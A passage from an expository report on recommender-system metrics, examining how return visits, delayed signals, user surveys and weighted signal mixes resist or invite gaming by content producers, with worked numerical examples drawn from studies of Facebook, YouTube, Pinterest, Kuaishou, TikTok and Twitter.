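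Returning to an app also involves a decision that watching the next video may not. In the model from *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, a user who feels an impulsive pull towards an item moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Someone who has closed the app has a chance to ask whether the last visit was worth it. But people also open apps out of habit or because of a notification, so a return can be as impulsive as a click.

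People may also stay away for reasons other than regret. Someone who found the right recipe on Monday has no need to look again on Tuesday. *Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) presents a model in which people visit more often when recommendations are good enough and less often when they aren't, but long use also depletes their interest. If long use does have this effect, a person who enjoyed a four-hour session might take longer to come back than someone who watched one mediocre video.

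### When early results reverse

Cunningham and colleagues describe two long-run tests, one in which Facebook removed quality terms and one in which YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos. In both, low-quality content increased activity at first but reduced it later.

Suppose, for example, that clickbait makes people look at 0.5% more posts per visit but reduces visits by a further 0.1% each month. After one month, people see 0.4% more posts in total. After five months, the two effects cancel out, and after two years, people see 1.9% fewer posts.

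YouTube's blog post reports only the later result of its test, a 0.5% increase in watch time over two and a half months. That result is compatible with an earlier dip, but both accounts come from the same YouTube employee, so they don't confirm each other.

Both platforms detected the harm using existing measures of activity, tracked for long enough that the totals also reflected how often people came back. The experiments provide less evidence about gaming. Facebook changed only what a random group of users saw, so producers were still making posts for the main ranking. The result shows that a later measure can detect the harm done by existing clickbait, but not how producers would respond if their reach depended on that measure.

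Some early gains last. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that people whose feeds rank posts by predicted engagement have substantially higher long-run retention than people with chronological feeds. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users roughly chronological feeds in 2020, time spent over three months fell by an average of 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. Immediate signals therefore seem to capture much of what keeps people on a platform. But a simple count of return visits can't establish whether people stay because they value the platform.

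### Telling value from impulse

Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, try to answer it by looking at when people return. In their model, each session affects later visits in two ways. An impulsive effect depends on how "moreish" the session was, and fades quickly. A deliberate effect depends on how much the user valued the session, and fades more slowly. At any moment, the user's visit rate is:

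visit rate = base rate + the sum over past sessions of (a₁ × b₁ × e^(−b₁t) + a₂ × b₂ × e^(−b₂t))

Here t is the time since the session, a₁ and a₂ are the average numbers of further visits that the impulsive and deliberate effects trigger, and b₁ and b₂ are how fast those effects fade. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process and also use it to study earthquakes, where each shock makes others more likely for a while.

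Suppose one kind of session is moreish, with a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and another is useful, with those two values swapped. The paper's simulations mostly use fading speeds of 4 and 1. If the unit of time is a day, 100 sessions of each kind directly trigger the following visits:

| When the user returns | Visits after 100 moreish sessions | Visits after 100 useful sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Within 6 hours | 27.5 | 15.2 |
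| Between 6 and 24 hours | 18.1 | 19.9 |
| After 24 hours | 4.4 | 14.9 |
| Total | 50 | 50 |

A platform that counted every return would see no difference between the useful and the moreish sessions. One that counted only returns within a day would favour the moreish sessions, by 46 to 35. After the first day, the useful sessions trigger more than three times as many visits as the moreish ones. A delayed signal can therefore still reward impulse if the delay is too short.

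Agarwal and colleagues prove that a platform with enough data on a user's visits can separate the two effects if they fade at different speeds. It can then rank items by their estimated value to that user. The proof requires sessions varied enough to reveal the user's reaction to every kind of content. It also assumes that what the platform shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before, but real recommenders usually adapt to each visit.

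The evidence so far comes from simulations. Ranking by estimated value achieved the highest possible utility. Ranking by value and moreishness combined, which stood in for engagement, achieved only about half as much, even when the two conflicted only slightly. But the simulated user fit the model's assumptions exactly. One test also used 1,024 samples of 1,000 sessions each from a single user, which would take a person who opened an app ten times a day 280 years to produce. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling data from people who behave alike, which would help only if those people also value the same things.

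The method would also count a lasting habit as value, because it assumes that impulse fades quickly. Agarwal and colleagues leave long-term addiction and strategic producers out of their model, and they warn that a platform could increase its daily users by making sessions leave people wanting more. If a producer found a trick that kept people coming back for weeks, the method would rate the content as highly valuable.

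### Many producers share one return

A platform also has to decide which producer to credit for a return visit. Agarwal and colleagues describe each session by the average of its items, so each video in a session of 20 contributes a twentieth of that average.

This makes the harm from a single video hard to detect. Suppose half of all users return the next day, and Ben's misleading video lowers that share by one percentage point in sessions that include it. The platform would need about 20,000 sessions with his video and 20,000 without it for the difference to be twice its standard error. If people watched 200 videos per session and his effect were a tenth as large, the platform would need about two million of each, and most videos never reach that many people.

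Shared credit also encourages free-riding. Suppose a trick brings Ben extra views worth 2, but disappointed people then visit the platform less often, and its producers lose views worth 10 in total. If Ben bears a twentieth of that loss, he loses 0.5 and comes out 1.5 ahead. Shared credit discourages investment in quality too. If an improvement costs Ben 2 and generates future views worth 10, he gets only 0.5 when 20 producers share the benefit equally.

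Agarwal and colleagues suggest giving more weight to items that drew more engagement, since these may have influenced the user more. That would concentrate the credit on those items, but Ben could then get more of the credit for each return by gaming clicks or watch time. A platform could instead count how often people return to a particular producer. Ben would then lose more by disappointing his viewers, but he would also gain more from tricks that bring them back.

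### How producers can manufacture returns

The simplest such trick is a cliffhanger. Ben could stop his video just before match point and post the rest the next day. Viewers would have to come back to see how it ends, even if they would rather have watched it all at once. Like withholding an ending to increase watch time, this is gaming only if viewers don't enjoy the suspense.

Games and apps can use streaks, which count consecutive days of use and reset to zero after a missed day. By day 50, a player may open a game mainly to protect the streak, though a language learner may be glad of one because it encourages regular practice. Timed rewards, such as free coins for logging in each morning, work similarly. In all these cases, the platform records a return whether the person came for the content or the reward.

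These methods undermine the assumption that impulse fades quickly. A daily streak can keep bringing people back for months, and Agarwal and colleagues' method would count this slow-fading effect as value. Waiting longer before counting returns wouldn't help, since a streak gives people more reason to return the longer it lasts.

An automated account can fake return visits by opening an app every day. A one-day delay adds little to its operator's costs as long as the platform doesn't remove the account, but longer delays give the platform more time to find it.

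A producer gains little from manufacturing return visits if the platform spreads credit for each return over the whole session. Ben would do all the work of making the cliffhanger and receive a twentieth of the credit. Spreading credit makes free-riding attractive, but it also discourages producers from manufacturing returns, and a platform can't easily remove one effect without the other.

### What platforms use instead of waiting

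Return visits are slow and hard to attribute, so platforms often look for earlier signals that predict them. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, where users browse and save images and links called Pins, did this.

The researchers selected people who had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. They tried to predict from a single day's behaviour which of these people would be active on at least three days in each of the following two weeks. About 4% reached that level. Given one person who became more active and one who didn't, their model would pick the right one 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

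After the researchers adjusted for the number of Pins each person had seen, people who clicked on more Pins tended to be less active later. Without that adjustment, clicks seemed to predict more activity, which suggests that they mostly reflected a lot of shallow browsing. Saving Pins and exploring related ones predicted more activity even after the adjustment. This agrees with the experience of participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop, who found that actions showing clear intent, such as bookmarking an item or following its producer, tended to matter more for retention.

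Pinterest therefore gives a Pin credit for valuable actions that follow it in the same session, such as saves, downloads and screenshots, with less credit for later ones. If a save at the next step is worth 1 and its value is multiplied by 0.9 for each further step, a Pin followed by saves one and four steps later receives 1 + 0.73 = 1.73. Pinterest also penalises Pins that people open and leave within a second, unless something worthwhile follows. Wang and colleagues report that these rewards improved engagement and retention in experiments, and Pinterest now uses them in its home feed, search and notifications.

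The data used to choose the signals are weaker evidence than the experiments. Users returned a median of about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions longer than five minutes than after shorter ones. But people who like Pinterest probably save more Pins, stay longer and return sooner anyway, so encouraging someone to save a Pin might not bring that person back.

Strategic producers would make this problem worse. Pinterest uses returns to decide which early signals to reward, but a producer can raise the early signals without causing any returns. For example, a producer can ask for saves as easily as for likes. If many producers asked for saves, saves would predict retention less well, and Pinterest would learn this only after more users had stopped coming back. Pinterest could avoid the wait by asking people whether they intend to return, but it would then be relying on their forecasts.

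### When a later loss deters a trick

Waiting to record a signal gives users time to notice that a video disappointed them. But if the producer gains reach immediately and loses it only after the signal arrives, the delayed loss makes gaming more attractive.

Suppose a trick gains Ben 10 now but loses him 15 later, when the platform notices that his viewers aren't coming back. Each week of delay multiplies the value he places on a gain or loss by 0.9, perhaps because he is impatient or might quit. If the loss comes after three weeks, it counts as 15 × 0.9³ = 10.9 to him today, which is more than the 10 he gains, so the trick isn't worthwhile. If it comes after four weeks, it counts as 15 × 0.9⁴ = 9.8, so the trick is worthwhile.

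The delay a platform can afford depends heavily on how patient producers are:

| Value today of 1 next week | Shortest delay at which the trick pays |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 week |
| 0.8 | 2 weeks |
| 0.9 | 4 weeks |
| 0.99 | 41 weeks |

A platform could compensate for a longer delay with a larger penalty. With a 12-week delay, the loss would have to be about 35 to deter Ben. But a penalty only deters producers who will still be using the account when it arrives. If Ben posts from a throwaway account and abandons it before then, he profits from the trick however long the delay, provided the account costs him less than 10. The owner of an established channel has more to lose, because they can't take their followers to a new account.

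The platform could also postpone the gain. If Ben had to wait four weeks for both the gain of 10 and the loss of 15, they would be worth 6.6 and 9.8 today, and the trick would fail. It would fail whenever both had the same delay, because he would discount them equally. A platform might do this by showing a new video to a small audience and waiting to see how many return before showing it to more people. That could work for a cookery course, but not for a video about today's match.

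Most platforms would rather train a model on past return visits and use it to predict immediately how each new video will affect them. This removes the delay, but the prediction has to rely on early signals, such as the title, the producer's record and the first viewers' reactions. Producers can imitate or manipulate some of these, as with saves on Pinterest.

### Slow learning and its effect on quality

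Two theoretical studies appear to disagree about whether a platform should respond slowly. *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* (Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues, 2022) finds that delay can prevent people from manipulating a learning system. *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems* (Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues, 2023) finds that slow learning removes the incentive to make good content.

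Haghtalab and colleagues study manipulation in which someone gives up something now to mislead a learner. For example, a shop might test prices to learn what a regular customer will pay, and the customer could refuse a price worth paying today so that the shop offers a lower one tomorrow. Similarly, a producer might spend more on fake viewing than the views immediately earn so that a recommender favours the channel in future.

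Their remedy is to hold back what the system learns from each action for D rounds. If the agent discounts each round by a factor γ and can earn at most 1 per round, everything it could gain from misleading the system is worth at most:

γ^D + γ^(D+1) + γ^(D+2) + … = γ^D ÷ (1 − γ)

The agent therefore won't give up more than this amount today. If γ is 0.9, the limit is 0.98 after a delay of 22 rounds and 0.10 after 44. Shorter delays don't guarantee any protection, because the limit is then above 1, the most the agent could sacrifice in a single round. Delay also forces the learner to work with older information, so Haghtalab and colleagues design algorithms that can learn well despite it.

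With a long enough delay, the agent does roughly what benefits it most under the current rules. That helps a shop that wants to know what customers will pay. But if a platform's current ranking rewards misleading titles, a producer may still benefit most from using them. Delay therefore protects the platform from producers who want to distort what it learns, but not from producers who game the existing proxy.

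Hu and colleagues' model contains no gaming. In each round, several producers make new content, and the platform recommends one producer based on past quality. The chosen producer earns 1, but effort reduces every producer's payoff. In the main version, the platform sees the quality of all content from earlier rounds, so it doesn't need a proxy.

The platform uses a standard algorithm called Hedge, or a version of it for users with different tastes. Hedge favours producers with better records, and its learning rate, η, determines how strongly. With two producers and η = 0.1, a producer whose total past quality is 1 higher than the other's gets about 52.5% of recommendations. Standard algorithms lower η over time, or keep it small throughout, so that no single round has too much influence.

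A producer deciding how much effort to make compares its cost with the future recommendations it will bring. Effort of size p costs p^c, where c is at least 1. It raises the chance of winning each later round by at most η × p. If the producer discounts each round by a factor β and the future is long, those later rounds have a combined value of β ÷ (1 − β). Effort is worthwhile only if p^c is no more than η × p × β ÷ (1 − β). Dividing both sides by p gives the paper's limit in simplified form, for c greater than 1:

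effort ≤ [η × β ÷ (1 − β)]^(1 ÷ (c − 1))

The full version multiplies η by the share of recommendations the platform doesn't make at random, and multiplies the value of later rounds by 1 − β^(T−t), where T − t is the number of rounds left. Both changes lower the limit.

Suppose cost is effort squared, β is 0.9 and η is 1 divided by the square root of the round number. A producer will then exert at most about 0.9 units of effort in round 100, 0.09 in round 10,000 and 0.009 in round 1,000,000. Quality tends towards zero even though the platform observes it perfectly, because each new piece of content has less influence on the producer's future than the one before. Hu and colleagues prove a similar result for a platform that sees feedback only on the content it recommends.

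Hu and colleagues attribute the difference between their study and the earlier one to the studies' aims. Haghtalab and colleagues want to discourage gaming, while Hu and colleagues want to encourage investment. The earlier study also has a single agent, whereas the later one has producers who compete with one another. In both models, when the platform learns slowly, an action taken today has less effect later, which weakens the incentive to mislead the platform but also the incentive to do good work.

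Hu and colleagues warn that if the platform raises the learning rate, there may be no equilibrium in which all producers choose the same quality. They propose instead that the platform keep using Hedge but permanently stop recommending any producer whose content falls below a set quality. This restores the incentive because a producer now loses all future recommendations after one bad piece of content.

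The standard can't be too high, or producers will prefer to cut their effort and accept the punishment. With P equally good producers, each wins 1/P of the recommendations on average. A producer who stops making an effort saves q^c per round, where q is the required quality, but loses all recommendations from the next round onwards. Complying is worthwhile as long as q^c is no more than β ÷ P, so the highest standard the platform can enforce is:

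q = (β ÷ P)^(1 ÷ c)

With β at 0.9 and cost equal to effort squared, this is 0.67 for two producers. The paper sets the standard just below this level and proves that, if the period is long enough, producers meet it in every round but the last. In the last round they make no effort, because they have no future recommendations to lose.

For 100 producers, the formula gives only 0.09, because each has a hundredth of the audience to lose. Hu and colleagues therefore propose another version that gives each producer its own standard and sends users to the producer whose standard suits them best. Producers no longer all compete for the same people, so each can have a larger audience and more reason to keep it. In the simplest case, the platform sends everyone to one producer and can demand a quality of up to 0.95.

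Both versions assume that the platform can detect poor quality immediately. If it had to wait for return visits, a producer could stop trying and keep winning recommendations until the data arrived. If we extend the calculation to a delay of D rounds, β becomes β^D. For two producers, a delay of 20 rounds would reduce the highest enforceable standard from 0.67 to 0.25.

Punishment also works only if the platform measures quality well and producers can't start again. If the platform judged quality by a proxy such as clicks, producers could meet the standard by gaming the proxy. A banned producer could open a new account, which the model assumes can't happen. Making new accounts wait for a large audience would restore some of the penalty, but it would also hold back honest newcomers.

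## Does asking users what they think of content resist gaming?

Survey answers are hard to game, but platforms rank most content by predictions of those answers, and producers can game the predictions. When a platform asks a viewer whether a video was worth watching, it gets an answer within seconds instead of waiting to see whether the viewer comes back. The question also gives the viewer a reason to stop and think, which a click or another minute of viewing doesn't.

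### Why a longer session can be worth less

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. When a guest empties the bowl, the host can't tell from that alone whether the guest wants a refill or hopes the host will put the chips somewhere else.

The model divides the user into two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app. It gains v on average from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants another with probability q. The impulsive self reacts only to the current item. With probability p, which the paper calls moreishness, the item tempts the user straight on to the next one before the reflective self can consider leaving. For each item, the user also gives up W, the value of whatever else they could have done with the time.

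A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user watches 1 ÷ (1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. In the second, the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self keeps going for another p ÷ (1 − p) items, each of which costs W and adds nothing:

session length = 1 ÷ (1 − q) + p ÷ (1 − p)

utility = (v − W) ÷ (1 − q) − W × p ÷ (1 − p)

If the utility would be negative, the user never opens the app. Suppose v is 1.5, W is 1 and q is 0.9, so the reflective self wants ten items on average:

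| Moreishness (p) | Items watched | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A platform that tracked only session length would see steady improvement until the user suddenly left. The paper proves that when only moreishness varies, the level that produces the longest sessions leaves the user with zero utility. But a platform could also reach 14 items with no moreishness, by raising q to about 0.93 so that the reflective self stays interested for longer. The user's utility would then be 7 instead of 1.

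The platform chooses the content in this model, so there are no strategic producers. If producers earned reach from session length, though, they would presumably raise whichever of p and q was easier to raise.

Surveys can help a platform tell the two apart. The paper suggests asking people how much time they want to spend and comparing the answers with how much they do spend. In the third row of the table, the user wants ten items and watches 14, and the four extra items show that the content is moreish. The platform could also check how satisfaction varies with session length. If satisfaction rises and then falls as sessions get longer, the content is probably valuable but very moreish. The paper recommends surveys mainly for this kind of diagnosis, because platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks.

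### Choosing a video and rating it

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025) apply a similar idea to single items. In their model, each item has enrichment (its real value to the user) and temptation (its immediate appeal). Both affect what people choose and how they rate it, but the model assumes that enrichment counts for more in ratings than in choices.

Suppose a documentary has an enrichment of 8 and a temptation of 2, while a prank video has 3 and 9. If enrichment makes up 40% of a choice and 80% of a rating, the scores are:

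| Video | Choice score | Rating score |
|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Prank video | 6.6 | 4.2 |

The viewer picks the prank video but would rate the documentary higher. Adding a unit of temptation raises a video's choice score by 0.6 but its rating by only 0.2, while adding a unit of enrichment raises them by 0.4 and 0.8. Ranking by ratings instead of choices therefore makes investing in quality more rewarding relative to gaming, though temptation still helps a little. The size of this advantage depends on how much more people reflect when rating than when choosing, which probably varies with what they are asked and when.

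A platform can't rely on ratings alone, because people don't always watch what they would rate highly. One of the paper's authors ordered the four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first DVD from Netflix and returned it unwatched four months later.

### What Twitter users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter by comparing what engagement ranking showed people with what they said they wanted. In February 2023, they hid each participant's engagement-ranked feed while collecting its tweets, then asked the participant to rate tweets from that feed and the chronological feed, shown in random order.

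The table gives the difference between the engagement-ranked feed and the chronological one, in standard deviations:

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Wanting more such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting more such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

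Engagement ranking strongly favoured angry political tweets, but participants preferred the political tweets in the chronological feed to those in the engagement-ranked feed. A writer who adds anger to get more engagement might therefore gain much less from a ranking based on what readers say they want.

Milli and colleagues built such a ranking by scoring each person's roughly twenty tweets as 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and keeping the ten with the highest scores. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one.

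However, it was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents. Hostility towards the reader's own side fell, while hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. A political writer could still do well under this ranking by attacking people the readers dislike. That wouldn't count as gaming if readers, on reflection, valued the attacks, but it could still harm other people. Milli and colleagues found that using hostility to break ties in tweets' scores greatly reduced this problem.

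They also warn that they had only about twenty tweets per person to re-rank, half of them chosen by the engagement algorithm. Readers might welcome civil tweets from the other side if the platform could find more of them. People had also written these tweets under Twitter's existing ranking, so the simulation can't show what they would write to win favourable survey answers.

### What makes a survey hard to game

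Recruiting helpers is less effective for gaming surveys than for gaming likes, because anyone can like a video but the platform chooses who gets a survey. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the Chinese short-video company Kuaishou that attaches a question to about 0.5% of views. If a producer sent 30 friends to watch a video there, there would be an 86% chance that none of them got the question.

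Users also have little to gain from a false answer. Survey answers are usually private, whereas likes are often visible to others, so people may use likes to greet a friend or show loyalty to a cause. Cunningham and colleagues report that some users strategically block accounts and report posts to influence what others see. Surveys are less useful for this because users have to wait to receive one, whereas they can report a post whenever they like.

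Finally, users answer after seeing at least some of the content, so a misleading thumbnail influences their answers less, but the exact timing matters. Kuaishou asks only people who have watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point, and shows the question below the video while it is still playing. It would never ask the people who click on Ben's false title and leave after five seconds. If Ben promised footage at the end, people might answer while still expecting to see it.

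Bakhshi and colleagues avoided the first problem in their study of Retentive Relevance, a survey about whether people intend to return for similar content. They asked the question right after randomly chosen videos, including ones the user had skipped.

### Who answers

Even if a platform chooses at random whom to ask, users decide whether to answer. On Kuaishou, a video with 100,000 views would produce about 500 questions. Fewer than 2% of the people who see the question respond, so the video would get at most ten answers.

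This low response rate makes the survey easier to game with automated accounts. An account that answered every question would supply as many answers as 50 ordinary viewers. With 2,000 automated views, Ben could expect about ten questions and ten favourable answers, as many as 100,000 real views would produce. At the TikTok price of $1.40 per 1,000 views, the automated views would cost him $2.80, although accounts that can recognise and answer a survey would presumably cost more.

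Willingness to answer also varies among real people. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes how TikTok corrects for this. TikTok trains one model to predict whether someone will answer a survey and another to predict what the answer will be. When training the second model, it weights each answer by 1 divided by the predicted chance that the person would answer.

Suppose 1,000 fans and 1,000 casual viewers see a survey about a video. Fans answer 10% of the time and 80% of them like the video, while casual viewers answer 1% of the time and 40% of them like it. The platform receives 84 favourable answers out of 110, or 76%, although only 60% of all 2,000 viewers like the video. If the platform counts each fan's answer ten times and each casual viewer's answer 100 times, it gets the correct 60%.

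The same weights could reduce the influence of automated accounts. An account that always answers would have a weight of about 1, compared with 50 for someone who answers 2% of the time. This would work only if the model correctly predicted that the account would answer. One of the model's most important inputs is the number of surveys a user has answered before, so it would have little data on a new account. An operator could also make accounts ignore most surveys, but each answer would then require about as many views as an answer from a real person.

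A more basic limit is that the correction works only if people who answer have the same opinions as similar people who don't. If casual viewers answer only when they love a video, giving their answers more weight makes the estimate worse.

### Gaming the prediction instead of the answer

Users answer survey questions about very few of the items they view, so platforms rank by predicted answers. Five of the seven platforms in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop already used item-level surveys this way. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with real answers, so they explained about 4% of the variation.

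The predictions also depend partly on the signals that surveys are supposed to improve on. Meta trains its survey model for Facebook Reels using the main ranking model's predictions as inputs. Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, updated in June 2026, lists ten of the system's most significant predictions, all of which concern behaviour, such as how long someone will watch a reel and how likely they are to like it. A producer who raises predicted watch time by gaming may therefore also raise predicted satisfaction.

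The Retentive Relevance study shows how this could affect a ranking. Its model estimates the probability that a user would say they were likely to return for similar posts. A video with a probability above 0.76 gets a fixed boost, and one below 0.38 gets a penalty that grows as the probability falls. Videos in between keep their original scores.

Suppose that, for videos like Ben's, the model calculates this probability from the expected share of the video that the user will watch:

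log-odds of a favourable answer = −1 + 4 × share watched

If the model predicts that people will watch half of Ben's video, the log-odds are 1, a probability of 0.73, so he gets no boost. He then starts promising footage at the end of his videos, which raises the predicted share to 55% and the probability to 0.77, so he gets the full boost. He has passed the threshold without improving anyone's answer, and his viewers may like his videos less than before.

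New answers can eventually correct the model. If many producers use the same trick, long viewing will less often go with favourable answers, and retraining will give it less weight. But that also penalises videos that hold people's attention without the trick. Retraining does little about a trick that only Ben uses, since a video with 50,000 views would get at most five answers at Kuaishou's rates. Pooling answers across all of a producer's videos would help, because a channel with ten million views might receive up to 1,000.

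This weakness is hard to avoid by building a better predictor from the same data. Bakhshi and colleagues found that survey answers had little mutual information with any engagement signal, so knowing one reveals little about the other. The answers are therefore worth collecting but hard to predict from engagement.

### What the platforms' tests found

Several platforms have tested rankings that use survey predictions on real users:

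| Study | What the survey asked | Results of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | How well the video matches the user's interests | High ratings up 5.4%, low ratings down 6.84%, total engagement up 5.2% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | Whether the user is likely to return for similar posts | Sessions per user up 0.03%, reported content down 1.36%, "not interested" responses down 2.6% |
| Li and colleagues | Whether the user is satisfied with the video | "Satisfied" answers up 0.5% to 0.9%, "dissatisfied" answers down 0.7% to 1.1%, watch time up about 0.5% |
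| Yu and colleagues | Whether the user liked recent videos, and whether a video was appropriate | Reports down 1.75%, dislikes down 2.57% |

Before its test, which involved more than ten million people, Meta compared its survey model with its earlier rules for inferring interests. The model classified 71.5% of videos correctly, compared with 59.5% for the rules, and found 66% of the videos that matched a user's interests, compared with 45%. But more than a third of the videos it marked as matches were not, so producers still have many errors to exploit.

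Bakhshi and colleagues first tested whether survey answers could help predict which users would come back the next day. In 18 countries, they asked users about returning, whether the video was worth their time, and whether it matched their interests, and collected about 60,000 to 75,000 answers to each question. A model without survey answers was right 78% of the time. Adding the answer about returning raised this to 83%, while adding either of the other answers made no significant difference.

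That comparison used people's actual answers, but the ranking has to use predicted ones. In the 14-day test of the ranking, the gain in sessions per user was small and uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.004% to 0.056%). In places, the paper gives the changes in this test as percentage points, which would make some of them much larger. In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improved retention. The newer studies provide some, but only over short periods.

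Short tests on a small share of traffic reveal little about how producers will adapt. Kuaishou's test lasted seven days and covered 5.1% of traffic. If a trick increased a video's reach by 10% under the new ranking, its total reach during the test would have risen by only about 0.5%, which few producers would notice. Once the platform used the ranking for everyone, the same trick would raise total reach by the full 10%. The tests show that survey predictions help a platform choose among existing videos, which producers made with other rankings in mind.

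A platform could check whether producers are adapting to its satisfaction predictor by continuing to survey people after launch. If predicted satisfaction rose while survey answers stayed the same, producers might be gaming the predictor. The platform could then find the kinds of video with the largest gap. This requires far fewer answers than judging every video separately.

### Gaming the answers themselves

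Producers have more influence over ratings when anyone can submit one. They can ask satisfied customers for five stars, coach them on what to write, or organise friends and followers to rate an item together. Mayzlin and colleagues found that the hotels with the most reason to plant reviews had about seven extra five-star reviews on TripAdvisor, probably as a result of such efforts.

Volunteered ratings can be misleading even when they are honest. Yu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which ratings for randomly selected items had a different distribution from ratings for items that people had chosen to rate. People tend to seek out things they expect to like, and may rate only those they feel strongly about.

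If every producer pushes for top marks, ratings rise without any improvement in quality, which is called rating inflation. For example, a seller might tell customers that four stars counts as a failure, and customers who don't want to harm the seller will give five. Once most people do this, a four-star rating actually looks bad, which adds to the pressure on everyone else to give five.

Inflation makes ratings less informative even if it affects all producers. Suppose 60% of honest viewers would give Ana's video five stars and 40% would give Ben's five. The platform would need about 48 ratings of each for the difference to be twice its standard error. If inflation raised the shares to 96% and 94%, it would need about 950 of each. Because the scale stops at five stars, inflation doesn't add the same amount to every score, so the platform can't undo it by subtracting a constant.

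Surveying viewers at random offers some protection against solicitation, since Ben doesn't know who will get a survey. If he asked everyone to answer "satisfied", about 199 of every 200 viewers on Kuaishou would hear the request but not get the survey. But so few people answer that the request could still work. Suppose his video has 100,000 views, so 500 viewers get the survey, and six of the ten who answer are favourable. If his request persuaded ten more of the 500 to answer favourably, the favourable share would rise from 60% to 80%. TikTok's weighting would correct this only if it accounted for his fans' increased willingness to answer.

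### How the wording affects the answers

Ratings can be high without gaming. Several participants in Cunningham and colleagues' workshop said it was hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, even in surveys. One reason is that a mildly amusing video can qualify as "worth your time" as easily as an excellent one. YouTube has used a scale with the options "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This gives people more positive options for distinguishing good videos from better ones, but they could become more generous with those words too.

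The wording also determines which tricks could still work on people who answer honestly:

| Question | What a producer could do |
|---|---|
| Are you satisfied with this video? | Delay the disappointment until after the platform has asked |
| Does it match your interests? | Make a poor video on a popular topic |
| Was it worth your time? | Make very short videos that cost viewers little time |
| Are you likely to return for more posts like this? | End on a cliffhanger |

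The last question, which asks users how likely they are to return, was the only one that improved predictions of next-day return in Bakhshi and colleagues' study, but it may be the easiest to influence with a cliffhanger. If Ben stopped his video just before match point, annoyed viewers could still truthfully say they were very likely to return. Asking whether the video was worth their time would be more likely to reveal their annoyance.

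Platforms can also choose a question because its answers support a change they already want to make. Cunningham and colleagues note that, according to former employees, Facebook chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers correlated with other measures of misinformation. People might enjoy a false rumour about a politician and still not consider it good for the world. Such a question could make some harmful posts less rewarding to produce, but it doesn't measure only how much users value a post.

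## Is a mix of many signals harder to game than one?

Ranking by several signals makes gaming harder if each signal needs its own trick and each trick takes more effort the further a producer takes it. Facebook, TikTok and X all rank by weighted sums, so they could benefit from this. But some tricks take the same effort however often a producer uses them, and others raise several signals at once.

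### Why spreading the weight can help

In Milli and colleagues' contest between two producers, the effort that goes into gaming a signal is proportional to its weight divided by its gaming cost. That effort then raises the score in proportion to the weight, so the weight counts twice. If we hold fixed the chance that a small push decides the contest, gaming inflates each producer's score in proportion to this sum:

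score inflation ∝ sum over all signals of (weight² ÷ gaming cost)

Suppose again that clicks have a gaming cost of 1, a survey has a gaming cost of 9, and the weights add up to 1. With equal weights, the sum of each squared weight divided by its signal's gaming cost is 0.25 ÷ 1 + 0.25 ÷ 9 = 0.278. With the survey alone, it is 1 ÷ 9 = 0.111. With a weight of 0.1 on clicks and 0.9 on the survey, it is 0.01 ÷ 1 + 0.81 ÷ 9 = 0.100. The score is therefore harder to inflate with a little weight on clicks than with the survey alone, even though clicks are easier to game.

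Moving a tenth of the weight from the survey to clicks lowers total inflation because producers put little effort into gaming a signal with so little weight. The change reduces inflation from the survey by 0.021, while clicks add only 0.010. The benefit disappears once clicks have more than a fifth of the weight.

Inflation is lowest when the weights are proportional to the gaming costs, and it then equals 1 divided by the sum of the costs. Ten equally weighted signals with a cost of 1 each would be as hard to inflate as one signal with a cost of 10. A platform couldn't choose its weights on this basis alone, though, because a signal can be hard to fake and still be a poor measure of what users value.

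Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026), in *Strategic Opinion Manipulation in Multiplex Networks*, prove a similar result about opinions that people report on several channels. In one of their examples, a city council combines comments on a zoning proposal from an online portal, a town-hall meeting and a mailing list. Residents can exaggerate on any channel, but the model applies a penalty that rises with the square of the exaggeration. A resident's power to shift the outcome depends on their squared influence on each channel divided by the penalty for exaggerating there. If each person's influence relative to others is the same on every channel, adding a new channel at a small enough weight reduces any existing distortion, however small the penalty for lying on the new channel.

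In a numerical example with six people, the person with the most extreme opinion can exaggerate easily on the first channel and even more easily on the second. The distortion is 0.174 with the first channel alone and falls to 0.143 when the second gets 22% of the weight. It returns to 0.174 when the second channel's weight is about 44%, and reaches 0.441 with the second channel alone.

Unlike video producers, the residents aren't competing for a place in a ranking. Each wants the overall opinion to be close to their own, so residents who exaggerate in opposite directions can cancel each other out. Exaggeration distorts the outcome only if those with the most power to shift it tend to lean the same way. Residents also supply the reports themselves, whereas Ben has to get clicks from viewers or bots.

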